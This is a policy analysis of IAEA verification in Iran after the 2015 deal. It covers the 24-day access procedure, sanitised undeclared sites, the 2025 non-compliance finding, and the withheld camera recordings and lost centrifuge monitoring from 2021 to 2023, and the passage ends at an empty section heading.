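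The following month, Amano told Reuters "Our tools are limited" when asked about Section T, in an interview carried in VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*. He said Iran had promised declarations, safeguards or access elsewhere in the deal, but he could find no such promise in this section. He wanted the Joint Commission to discuss this and thought that simply defining the technology more clearly would help.

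Because the section does not mention the IAEA, Russia concluded that the IAEA had no authority over it. Haley responded that Moscow was trying to "shield Iran" from inspection, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Russia Trying To 'Shield Iran' From Some Nuclear Inspections* (2017). Blanc, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, instead attributed Russia's position to a long-standing worry that the IAEA would expand from safeguards into disarmament. In his view, Russia did not want it to develop new tools for this purpose.

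The Western powers had the stronger legal case, because the Security Council had asked the IAEA to verify Iran's nuclear-related commitments without excluding any. The Agency's quarterly report of August 2017 listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying. But this authority did not give the Agency a way to check the ban.

Blanc argued that the Additional Protocol provided most of what was needed. The IAEA reportedly believed that it could carry out 90 to 95 percent of its Section T work under the protocol, and no case had yet arisen in the remainder. This figure describes how much of the task the Agency's legal powers covered, not how likely inspectors were to discover secret design work.

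IAEA technical managers reportedly wanted to add a baseline declaration, in which Iran would list any past work or equipment that Section T now barred, and an agreed set of technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc opposed both. He expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought a list of specifications might in effect allow Iran to use equipment just below the thresholds. He preferred to let inspectors judge each case in context.

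His objection to the specifications is convincing, but even an incomplete declaration would have been useful. If inspectors had later found equipment that it left out, they could have shown that Iran's statement was false without first proving what the equipment was for. Amano continued to support the idea, saying in November 2017 that a baseline declaration would help (Manson, 2017, *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal*).

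The dispute also came to involve military sites, which Iranian officials had claimed they could close to inspectors. Blanc replied that the ban and the IAEA's right of access applied everywhere, and that Iran had let inspectors into military sites before, though not consistently. Amano called the value of such visits "overly exaggerated" and said that the Agency had reached every location it needed to visit.

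Amano's statement depended on what the IAEA knew at the time. The agency later concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment from its old secret programme at Turquzabad, a Tehran warehouse district, from 2009 to 2018. The material or equipment was therefore still there when he spoke, nearly two years after the deal's monitoring began.

### The 24-day access procedure

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors could visit an undeclared location with 24 hours' notice. But if Iran said it was unable to admit them, the protocol set no deadline for settling the matter. Section Q added a deadline for disputes over suspected undeclared nuclear material or activities, or any other breach of the deal, at undeclared locations.

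1. Before the clock starts, the IAEA explains its concern to Iran and asks for clarification. The deal sets no time limit for this exchange.
2. On day 0, if Iran's explanation has not resolved the concern, the IAEA requests access. It gives its reasons in writing and makes the relevant information available to Iran.
3. Iran and the IAEA have until day 14 to agree on a visit or some other way to settle the question. Iran may propose an alternative, which the Agency has to consider promptly.
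4. If they fail to agree, members of the Joint Commission have until day 21 to advise on what Iran must do. They can decide by consensus or by five votes out of eight.
5. Iran has until day 24 to do it.

If Iran still refused, the other parties could begin the dispute process that led to renewed UN sanctions. The whole procedure could take longer than 24 days because the opening exchange had no deadline.

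The voting rule mattered because Iran sat on the Joint Commission. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five of the eight seats, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, the remaining four could no longer force a visit without the support of Russia or China, if the threshold of five votes still applied.

*Inspections and Monitoring* says the procedure lasts 15 years, though the paragraphs that set it out contain no end date. If the paper is right, the ban on design work would have continued after January 2031 without the deadline that helped to enforce it.

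### Could Iran clean a site in 24 days?

Critics feared that Iran would use the delay to remove the evidence. Iran would learn from the request which place the IAEA suspected and why. *Inspections and Monitoring* answers that the result would depend on what Iran was hiding. An enrichment or conversion plant is too large to remove in a few weeks, and the IAEA could wait to ask until construction was too far along to conceal. Iran would have a much better chance of hiding a small laboratory that handled no nuclear material.

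The chapter supports this with two earlier cases. In 2003 Iran had more than six months to clean the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge workshop, and inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there. At Lavisan-Shian, a Tehran site linked to weapons research, Iran bulldozed the buildings and put in a garden and a playground before inspectors arrived in 2004 and found no trace of nuclear work.

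Better evidence came after Israeli agents removed a large collection of documents on Iran's past weapons work from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The documents describe the Amad Plan, a weapons programme that Iran ran in the early 2000s, and the IAEA now has the whole archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Iran says the Israeli material is fabricated.

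If the archive is genuine, it shows how little the 24-day procedure could do about design knowledge. Files contain no uranium, and their owners could move them within a day of an access request. A foreign intelligence service found them, rather than the inspectors. Keeping them also did not clearly breach Section T, which doesn't mention storing old designs.

In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities. The inquiry eventually covered four places. Inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020: Turquzabad; Varamin, a suspected former uranium processing plant; and "Marivan", a suspected explosives test site. They found man-made uranium particles at all three. The IAEA did not return to the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because it expected to learn nothing there.

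| Site | When the clearing took place | When inspectors went in | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | 2003, over more than six months | 2003 | Enriched uranium particles |
| Lavisan-Shian | Late 2003 to early 2004 | June 2004 | No trace |
| Varamin | 2004 | August 2020 | Natural uranium processing traces |
| Turquzabad | From November 2018 | February 2019 | Natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium |
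| Marivan | 2019 to 2021 | 2020 | Depleted uranium particles |

Varamin is the clearest evidence that uranium traces are hard to remove. Iran demolished most of the site's buildings in 2004, yet samples taken there 16 years later contained particles consistent with uranium conversion. At Turquzabad, some uranium traces remained after three months of scraping and landscaping.

Lavisan-Shian complicates the rule. The IAEA now believes that Iran drilled and processed natural uranium metal there in 2003, so the site should have held traces. Albright and colleagues write that Iran cleared the site so thoroughly that inspectors could not take useful samples, and that it refused to let them examine the rubble it had hauled away. In January 2022 the Agency, still without a full explanation, decided that pursuing the matter further was unlikely to be fruitful, partly because Iran had levelled the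 site.

The demolition had taken months, though, and satellites had photographed it. The Institute for Science and International Security published the pictures, and the IAEA used them to request the 2004 visit. Iran would have struggled to repeat such a large operation within 24 days without drawing attention. Smaller demolitions were easier. Albright and colleagues report that Iran hastily razed the support buildings at Marivan after the IAEA first asked to visit. Iran later demolished a control bunker that inspectors had been unable to enter during their visit.

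Traces also can't show where the material went. The IAEA believes that some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018, before its inspectors arrived, and it does not know where they were taken. Iran says that workers dismantled all the containers there, and it promised to say where the remains were. According to the IAEA, it had not done so by February 2025. Twenty-four days would probably have been too little time to remove every particle from a site like this, but ample time to drive the containers away.

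None of these visits tested the deadline, because the IAEA made them under the Additional Protocol. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA first requested access to Marivan in 2019, so inspectors waited at least seven months to get in. The IAEA's board had to adopt a resolution in June 2020 before Iran agreed to the Varamin and Marivan visits that August. Iran also obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask, which would have given it more time to prepare. Iran ended the protocol and the deal's access procedure in February 2021.

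### The May 2025 assessment

In November 2024 the board asked for a comprehensive assessment of the undeclared sites, and the IAEA delivered a 22-page report on 31 May 2025. Grossi summarised its conclusions for the board on 9 June, saying that the sites had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s and that some of the work had used nuclear material that Iran never declared. The IAEA could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards.

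Accounts of the report differ on which three sites belonged to the programme. BBC's *Iran significantly growing uranium stockpile, warns UN nuclear agency* names Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Albright and colleagues list Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, and describe Turquzabad as the place where Iran later kept what was left. Their version fits the details better:

- Lavisan-Shian was a headquarters of the weapons programme, where the IAEA believes Iran used undeclared natural uranium in making weapon-related parts in 2003.
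- Varamin was a pilot plant for processing ore and making uranium compounds, including small amounts of UF6. It operated from 1999 to 2003.
- Marivan was a site for explosives tests related to weapons development. The IAEA believes that Iran planned to use nuclear material in a test there, but has no information on whether the test took place.
- Turquzabad was the later storage site. The IAEA observed containers moving in and out from 2010 to 2018 on satellite images.

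The report linked these places for the first time, partly through missing uranium. In the late 1990s, Iran produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. The IAEA believes the uranium used at Lavisan-Shian came from this batch. It can't tell whether Iran used up the rest, mixed it into declared stocks or still has it.

Ten kilograms of natural uranium contain about 70 grams of U-235, far less than the 25 kg in a significant quantity, so the missing metal would contribute almost nothing to a bomb. It matters more as evidence of what Iran was doing in 2003 and of how incomplete its declarations were.

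The IAEA had already stopped treating Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as open questions, in 2022 and 2023. Albright and colleagues stress that the Agency called them "no longer outstanding", not resolved. It did not withdraw its findings about either site.

In Iran's favour, the IAEA also reported in the assessment that it had found no credible indications that an undeclared structured programme was still under way, and US intelligence agencies agreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Albright and colleagues thought the word "structured" was misleading, because Iran had continued some weapons-related work after 2003, on a smaller scale and better hidden. They also criticised the Agency for leaving out most of the roughly 15 other major sites described in the archive.

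Iran's work at these sites long predated Section T, so none of it breached the 2015 ban. The inquiry concerned Iran's older duty to declare all its nuclear material. It could proceed because uranium had left traces that inspectors could sample. If Iran had only run computer simulations, inspectors would have had no such traces to start from.

### Iran's reply

Iran answered on 3 June 2025 in an 18-page note, published as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It denied having any undeclared nuclear material or activities. It accused the IAEA of relying on forged documents and unverified photographs from Israel, an enemy that had assassinated Iranian scientists. It also complained that the report made allegations the IAEA had never discussed with Iran, such as the presence of UF6 cylinders at Varamin.

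Iran gave an innocent explanation for each site. It said the city had taken over Lavisan-Shian to build a road, and that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical, until this became unprofitable in 2004. Turquzabad, according to Iran, was a district of ordinary warehouses, where a tenant had altered the ground at the landlord's request. Iran said scrap collectors had torn down an abandoned building at Marivan, and the explosions there had been controlled disposals of old munitions.

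Iran blamed sabotage for the particles. It said its security services had recently found further clues that someone had deliberately contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad, and it offered to provide more information about the network responsible. Two years earlier, it had told the IAEA that it had exhausted all its efforts to find out where the particles came from.

Particles alone can't rule out sabotage, and Iran had reason to distrust information from Israel. But a saboteur would have had to plant several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad, including some with the same signature as uranium at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. Iran disputes that match and says it never received the supporting data. Sabotage also would not explain the container movements over eight years, though Iran considers them normal for a scrapyard. The IAEA did not find Iran's explanations technically credible.

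Iran's objection is stronger for Marivan. The IAEA closed that file after Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium. The Agency's remaining conclusions about the site depend more on photographs and documents, whose authenticity outsiders cannot easily check.

Iran's other main argument was that the board had already closed the matter. In December 2015, after Amano submitted what the Congressional Research Service describes as a "final assessment" of possible military work, the board adopted a resolution that ended its consideration of the subject. The Arms Control Association finds this argument unconvincing. Iran could answer the new questions without confessing to a past weapons programme. It only had to help the IAEA account for nuclear material, which the safeguards agreement already required. Inspectors collected the particles in 2019 and 2020, so the board could not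 have considered them in 2015.

### The non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the board also accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and repeatedly failing to give credible explanations. The board did not find that Iran was building a weapon or had breached Section T.

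Nineteen of the 35 board members voted in favour, DW reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 countries abstained and two did not vote. A milder resolution a year earlier had passed by 20 votes to two, with 12 abstentions, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024).

Experts who agreed that Iran had broken its obligations were divided over whether to hold the vote. Albright and colleagues wanted the board to go further and refer Iran to the Security Council. They noted that a 2005 finding of non-compliance had brought more effort and better information to the investigation. The Arms Control Association feared that a resolution would damage the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States, and predicted that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear work or reducing cooperation.

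Iran responded to the resolution by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for Fordow. The Israeli attacks began the next day, so it is impossible to tell whether the resolution alone would have made Iran more or less willing to explain the particles.

The board did not report the breach to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, because this required a separate resolution (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years. The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with China, Russia and Niger opposed and eight abstentions (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Because China and Russia can veto any new measures in the Council, the referral gave the IAEA no obvious way to obtain the answers it had been seeking since 2019.

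## The February 2021 suspension and the stored camera data

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the extra access that the 2015 deal required. It let the deal's cameras and instruments keep running but withheld their data, which it offered to release once the United States lifted sanctions. The IAEA and Iran meant this arrangement to last three months, but it continued, with interruptions, for more than fifteen.

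### From the US withdrawal to the Iranian law

President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal, and his government then restored sanctions on Iran. Iran kept to the main limits for another year, then announced on 8 May 2019 that it would start cutting back its commitments.

For almost two years, the cuts affected Iran's uranium work but not what inspectors could see. Iran exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit on 1 July 2019 and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit a week later. By late September it was using advanced centrifuges to accumulate enriched uranium, and in November it restarted enrichment at Fordow. On 5 January 2020 it announced that its programme no longer had any operational restrictions, but that it would keep cooperating with the IAEA "as in the past". Inspectors could therefore document each breach. In November 2020 they put the stock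 at 2,443 kg of uranium, about 12 times the limit, according to The Iran Primer.

This sequence suited a government that wanted sanctions relief. The breaches put pressure on the other parties, and the IAEA's reports made the breaches credible. Iran could also still withdraw the inspectors' access later.

In late November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led the Amad Plan, Iran's earlier weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel. In December Iran's parliament passed the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests". As Davenport and Masterson explain, the law required the government to end all inspections beyond the safeguards agreement within two months unless the United States lifted the Trump administration's sanctions. It also required Iran to produce 120 kg a year of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran began enriching to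 that level at Fordow on 4 January 2021, about two weeks before Joe Biden became US president.

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent after the suspension. On 11 April 2021 an explosion hit the Natanz site, and Iran called it sabotage. Two days later Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich to 60 percent, and it began production on 17 April.

### The legal argument

When Iran announced its first cuts in May 2019, it cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. In paragraph 26, Iran said it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. Paragraph 36 sets out a dispute process. A party that believes others are not meeting their commitments complains to the Joint Commission and can then go to foreign ministers and an advisory panel. If that fails and the matter is serious enough, the party may stop performing its own commitments. Iran argued that US sanctions had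 taken away the benefits it received in exchange for its restrictions, so it could suspend its commitments until those benefits were restored.

Britain, France and Germany rejected this argument. Iran had a reasonable case under paragraph 26, which neither limits what Iran may stop doing nor requires it to go through the Joint Commission first. The deal's extra monitoring was one of Iran's commitments, so the argument applied to it too.

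The suspension did not cover the safeguards agreement, which is a separate treaty obligation. Iran nevertheless included modified Code 3.1, the rule on reporting new facilities early, in the list of "voluntary transparency measures" that it sent to the IAEA on 15 February 2021. The IAEA reported that its director general, Rafael Grossi, objected the next day.

By then, both Iran and the new Biden administration had signalled that they wanted to return to compliance, but they had not agreed on the steps or their order, according to the Arms Control Association. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, said all of Iran's breaches were "reversible" if the United States lifted sanctions. The US State Department replied in August 2021 that further breaches would give Iran no negotiating leverage. The three European governments warned the same month that Iran's advances were complicating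 a return to the deal, and said the limits on the IAEA's access deepened their concern.

### The understanding of 21 February 2021

Grossi had warned Iran on 11 February that the IAEA might never recover the knowledge it would lose. He then flew to Tehran. Two days before the suspension, he and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, reached what both sides called a "temporary bilateral technical understanding".

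The published text, the IAEA's *Joint statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), has only three points. Iran would continue to apply its safeguards agreement in full, the IAEA would continue its "necessary verification and monitoring activities" for up to three months, and the two sides would keep the understanding under review. They did not publish the technical annex that contained the details. Later IAEA reports and official statements show how it worked:

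1. The IAEA's devices stayed where they were and kept recording.
2. The recordings stayed in Iran under seal. Inspectors could service the devices and change the storage media, but could not examine the data.
3. Iran would release the recordings if the parties restored the deal.
4. If the talks failed, Iran could erase them. Its atomic energy organisation warned that the footage would be "deleted forever".

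Murphy (2021) reported in *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire* that the IAEA had described a "black-box-type system". The term compares the system to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators read only after a crash.

Iran and the IAEA described the condition for releasing the stored camera data differently. Iran's atomic energy organisation tied it to the lifting of US sanctions. In June 2022 the IAEA wrote that the arrangement would let it recover its knowledge "if and when" Iran resumed its commitments under the deal. Since Iran would not resume them without sanctions relief, the two conditions were nearly the same in practice, and the IAEA could not meet either by itself.

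The two sides also disagreed about who held the data. Grossi said in May 2021 that the recordings were in the Agency's custody at each site. RFE/RL reported that Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said Iran had them and would not hand them over. The seals and encryption protected the recordings well against alteration, but the IAEA had no copies and could not stop Iran from destroying the originals.

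### What the recordings could and could not replace

The arrangement covered the deal's extra cameras, the enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant and a flow meter at the heavy water plant near Arak. By June 2022 the IAEA had 27 of these extra cameras, including some it had added at new workshops. The arrangement did not cover the cameras the IAEA needed for its work under the safeguards agreement.

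The table draws on the IAEA's report of May 2021, which lists the work that inspectors could no longer do.

| Subject | What kept recording | What inspectors lost even if Iran later released the data |
|---|---|---|
| Main Natanz enrichment plant | Enrichment monitor | Daily visits on request, and checks on uranium still inside the cascades |
| Centrifuges in storage | Cameras | Daily visits on request |
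| Rotor tubes and bellows | Workshop cameras | Iran's declarations, and inspectors' own counts of the parts |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Cameras at production sites | Iran's information on production and imports |
| Heavy water | Flow meter | Iran's reports on its stock |
| Undeclared locations | Nothing | Short-notice visits and environmental samples |

The last row was the most serious loss, because inspectors needed short-notice visits to look for rotor workshops that had no cameras.

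Grossi said publicly that once the IAEA had the data, "we will know exactly what happened", including how many components Iran had made. That would have been true only if Iran made all its components in front of the cameras, every camera worked and Iran released all the data. In May he was more cautious, calling the arrangement a "stop-gap measure" to avoid "flying completely blind", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June* (2021).

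Inspectors could still account for most of the uranium because the safeguards agreement remained in force. They regularly visited Natanz and Fordow and verified enriched uranium once Iran had removed it from the cascades. On 16 February 2021 they verified a total stock of 2,967.8 kg. From then on, the IAEA had to rely partly on Iran's estimates, which put the total at 3,241.0 kg on 22 May. By the end of August the stock included an estimated 10 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing about 6 kg of U-235, a quarter of a significant quantity. The withheld recordings mattered more for centrifuges, ore and heavy water, for which the IAEA had no comparable measurements of its own.

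### Extension, lapse and the September agreement

Talks on reviving the deal began in Vienna in April 2021 and were still under way when the understanding expired on 24 May. Grossi and Salehi agreed that the devices would keep running and Iran would keep the recordings for one more month. Grossi confirmed that Iran would have erased the first three months of data at this point under the February terms, but said it would no longer do so.

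Four days later Iran gave a different account in a letter to the Agency. According to the IAEA, Iran wrote that it had not extended the understanding and had only decided not to erase the recordings for up to a month. The difference mattered because Iran could reverse its own decision without consulting anyone, while an agreement would have bound both sides.

The one-month extension ended on 24 June, six days after Ebrahim Raisi won Iran's presidential election. Grossi had written to Iran a week earlier to ask what would happen next, and on 25 June the IAEA reported that Iran had not replied. Iranian officials later indicated informally that the devices were still running and that Iran was keeping the data. The IAEA could not check this because it had not been able to visit the equipment since 25 May.

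The memory cards and batteries needed replacing at least every three months, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2021) explains, and that deadline passed around 24 August. On 7 September the IAEA told its board that its confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined".

Grossi returned to Tehran on 12 September and reached an agreement with Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor. The IAEA reported that inspectors could service the equipment and change the storage media, which would remain in Iran, sealed by both sides. Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment* (2021) links the agreement to the Western powers' decision to hold back a resolution against Iran at the board meeting soon afterwards.

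Inspectors serviced the equipment from 20 to 22 September, but Iran kept them out of the centrifuge workshop at Karaj, where it had removed the cameras after an attack in June. The IAEA called this contrary to the agreement. Gharibabadi replied that the agreement covered only "identified equipment" and that Iran had already told the Agency this did not include Karaj. He added that Iran's decisions about the devices were political and that the Agency should not treat them as one of its "entitlements", according to China Daily (2021).

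The IAEA continued to service the equipment every three months until June 2022. That month its board criticised Iran over the undeclared sites, and Iran had the IAEA remove the equipment.

### Why stored data was a poor substitute

Monitoring is useful largely because governments can respond to what it reveals. If a workshop had secretly sent 50 rotors to another site in March 2021, the cameras might have recorded it, but nobody outside Iran would have known. By the time Iran released the images, the rotors could have been enriching uranium for a year or more.

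Iran would also have been least likely to release the recordings if they showed something incriminating. But its refusal to release them was not evidence of wrongdoing, because it would have withheld them even if it had nothing to hide, as a way to obtain sanctions relief.

The recordings also depended on equipment that could fill up or be destroyed. From 25 May to 20 September 2021, the IAEA went 118 days without access to most of the equipment. A memory card with room for 90 days of images would have been full for the last 28. The cards may have had spare capacity, but the IAEA could not check for gaps because it had no access to the data. The attack on Karaj destroyed one of the cameras there.

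A gap in the footage makes the rest of the record less valuable. If the IAEA wants to know how many rotors Iran made over 15 months, complete footage of 12 months gives it only a minimum, because Iran could have made any number up to the workshop's capacity in the other three. Damage to the record therefore left Iran with less to offer and less reason to preserve the rest.

Iran could ask for something new at each deadline. In February 2021 it offered the data in return for sanctions relief. In September it allowed inspectors to change memory cards, and the Western powers held back their resolution, but the IAEA still received no recordings. In August 2022 Raisi also demanded that the IAEA close its investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites before the deal could be restored. Because Iran had tied the recordings to the deal, this became a condition for releasing them as well.

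### Whether it bought useful time

Grossi defended the understanding by saying it had "left the door ajar" for diplomacy. In February 2021 this was a strong argument. The Iranian law ruled out normal access, so without the understanding the deal's devices would probably have stopped recording. Any return to the deal would then have started with a gap in the IAEA's knowledge. The understanding kept the devices running and did not require the IAEA to give up any of its rights under the safeguards agreement.

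The arrangement could have worked roughly as Grossi intended for its first four months, until the Karaj attack on 23 June. If the Vienna talks had succeeded by then, the IAEA would have received an almost continuous record of the known sites. It would still have had to search for unknown ones, but it could have resumed the Additional Protocol visits at the same time.

The talks failed, and Iran used the delay to expand its enrichment capacity. At the main Natanz plant, it was operating two cascades of advanced centrifuges in February 2021 and ten by the end of August 2022. Inspectors could count these machines on their visits, but did not know how many more Iran had built. The cameras also gave Iran leverage over the IAEA's board, whose members knew that Iran might switch them off if the board criticised it. Iran did switch cameras off when the board criticised it in June 2022.

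On balance, the original understanding was worth having because it required little of the IAEA and could have preserved much of the monitoring record. The case for relying on it weakened once the record had gaps and Iran had stopped answering letters about them. The September agreement kept most of the devices running, but it could not restore the data lost at Karaj or give the IAEA any current information.

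### What became of the recordings

No public report shows that the IAEA ever received the camera recordings. In 2022 Iran's acting ambassador to the IAEA repeated that the agency would have no access to the cameras' memory until Iran returned to full compliance with the deal, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*. That September, the IAEA reported that the data from February 2021 to June 2022 was still in Iran under the agency's seal. The agency would first have to establish whether the recordings were complete and accurate. Even if they were, it expected "considerable challenges" in matching Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water to what it had known before the suspension.

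Iran agreed in March 2023 to allow some monitoring again, but the terms were vague. The Arms Control Association wrote that it was unknown whether the IAEA would get the older data. Two months later, Davenport noted that Grossi had still not said whether the Agency would have access to recordings from the cameras it was reinstalling. By May 2025 the IAEA no longer expected to restore the lost record.

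Some of the recordings may no longer exist. In June 2022 inspectors sealed the data from the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops in Isfahan and left it at those sites. Israeli strikes hit centrifuge workshops in both cities in June 2025.

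## How inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuges

The stored recordings mattered most for Iran's centrifuge workshops, because the IAEA had no other continuous record of how many machines Iran was making. An attack on one workshop in June 2021 left a gap in that record, and a year later Iran had the remaining cameras removed. By 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could not recover the missing information.

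### The attack at Karaj

The workshop in the TESA complex at Karaj, near Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuge parts that inspectors counted under the deal. Four IAEA cameras covered it. On 23 June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage damaged the site. Iran blamed Israel and removed the cameras.

The IAEA asked on 9 July to check the cameras and received no reply. It asked again on 12 August, adding that it needed working cameras in place before the workshop resumed production. Iran answered on 30 August that inspectors could go to the premises of its atomic energy organisation to look at the cameras.

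Inspectors saw the four cameras on 4 September, 73 days after the attack. The IAEA reported that one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining the contents, so they did not know whether the data was readable. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remains Iran showed them.

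Iran's atomic energy organisation later said sabotage had destroyed the records. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that Grossi called the disappearance "very strange" and said he hoped for an answer. An explosion could have destroyed the unit, but Iran had held the remains for more than ten weeks, so inspectors could not establish what had happened to it.

### Six months without cameras

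The IAEA believed its 12 September 2021 agreement with Iran covered the workshop at Karaj, but Iran denied this. Inspectors tried to enter the workshop once in September and twice in October to install new cameras, and Iran turned them away each time. On 28 October Iran wrote that it had no legal duty to let them replace the cameras, and that it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the old ones to attack the site. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) reports that Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea and offered to let Iran examine the cameras with IAEA officials present.

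Iran offered no public evidence for its suspicion. The cameras stored their images on site instead of sending them to Vienna, so an attacker could not have obtained the pictures just by breaking into the IAEA's computers. Someone could in principle have altered a camera before it reached Iran, though Grossi insisted that nobody could tamper with them. Iran was in a good position to check, since it had kept the four cameras all summer. Iran was understandably worried about foreign equipment in a workshop that saboteurs had just attacked, but that doesn't explain why it resumed production before settling the matter.

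Production had apparently restarted in August. Officials told The Wall Street Journal in November that the workshop had since made parts for about 170 advanced centrifuges, and that they had no evidence that Iran had diverted any. The IAEA could not confirm that the workshop was running.

On 1 December the IAEA confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow with a cascade of 166 IR-6 machines. Asked whether these had come from Karaj, Grossi said "it would be a logical conclusion". The two figures nearly match, which supports his answer but does not prove it. Iran had also installed new centrifuges at Natanz that autumn, and the IAEA did not state in its report where any of the machines had been made.

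Iran gave way after the United States threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's board before the end of the year. Under the agreement of 15 December, published by the IAEA, the Agency would supply a sample camera on 19 December for Iranian security and judicial officials to analyse in front of inspectors. It would then install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month, but Iran would still withhold the footage.

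Grossi said the new cameras would help the Agency "put the story back together", but they could only record what happened after they were installed. In June 2022 the IAEA acknowledged that it could not be certain the workshop had been idle before then, and that because of the lost data it could not compile a full record of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. Part of the loss was therefore already permanent a year before Iran ordered the other cameras removed. The IAEA still expected to be able to compare any future Iranian declaration with the remaining recordings.

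### Production moves to Isfahan and Natanz

The new cameras at Karaj ran for about three weeks. On 19 January 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would make rotor tubes and bellows at a new location in Isfahan instead. Three days later inspectors sealed every production machine at Karaj and took the cameras down, and on 24 January they set up cameras in the Isfahan workshop.

The sealed machines went to the Natanz site instead of Isfahan. Iran reported the move on 4 April, according to the IAEA, and inspectors found the machines there the same day with the seals in place. On 12 April inspectors installed cameras around the machines and removed the seals. Iran said it would start them the next day, the IAEA reported.

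Nobody from the IAEA had watched the machines travel across the country, but the intact seals showed that they had not been running between January and April. If the Isfahan workshop made anything in those months, it must have used other machines. The IAEA could not tell whether this had happened, because it was not allowed to open the recordings that would have shown it.

### The removal of June 2022

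On 6 June 2022 Grossi told the board that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for the uranium traces at three undeclared sites. The board then passed a resolution expressing "profound concern" at Iran's insufficient cooperation. Iran told the IAEA in a letter dated 8 June that it would remove the equipment used for monitoring beyond the safeguards agreement, and asked the agency to send inspectors for the removal.

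Between 9 and 11 June inspectors took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant and the flow meter at the heavy water plant. They stored the equipment at each location under IAEA seal. About 40 other cameras stayed because they were used for the safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Those 40 or so made up about 60 percent of the total, though Iran's atomic energy organisation claimed 80 percent.

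The removal also ended the recording of any machines that Iran withdrew from its store of old centrifuges at Natanz.

Grossi warned that unless the IAEA restored the equipment within three to four weeks, the loss would be a "fatal blow" to the accuracy that the parties to the deal required. The IAEA was more measured in its written report. It wrote that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the existing recordings after a short interruption, but that a longer one would call for much stricter inspection. The equipment was still in storage on 9 July 2022, four weeks after the last removal.

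The threat of a board meeting had helped to get cameras back into Karaj in December, but the IAEA lost all 27 cameras within days of the board's resolution in June. The board had to weigh pressing its questions about old uranium traces against the risk that Iran could withdraw equipment in response. It is hard to fault the board for pressing them, since the IAEA could not look at the recordings anyway, but the decision did real harm if the deal was still going to be revived.

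### The cameras reinstalled in 2023

Grossi returned to Tehran in March 2023. In a joint statement of 4 March, published by the IAEA, Iran agreed "on a voluntary basis" to allow further monitoring, with details to be settled later. Grossi said afterwards that this meant reinstalling the deal's cameras and other devices to monitor rotor and bellows manufacture, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comments on the Recent IAEA NPT Safeguards Report*. The statement included none of these details, and Iran's atomic energy organisation soon gave a different account of what Iran had accepted.

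The IAEA regained much less monitoring than Grossi had described. In May 2023 it installed cameras at the Isfahan workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the IAEA (2023) reported. Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said there were ten, according to Iran International's *Iran Says 10 IAEA Cameras Reinstalled In Esfahan Nuclear Site*. In its September report, the IAEA (2023) said it had no access to the cameras' data.

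The ten new cameras were just over a third of the number removed. No camera had recorded the workshops for the previous eleven months, and inspectors could not use either the old or the new recordings while Iran withheld them.

### Why later evidence cannot close the gap

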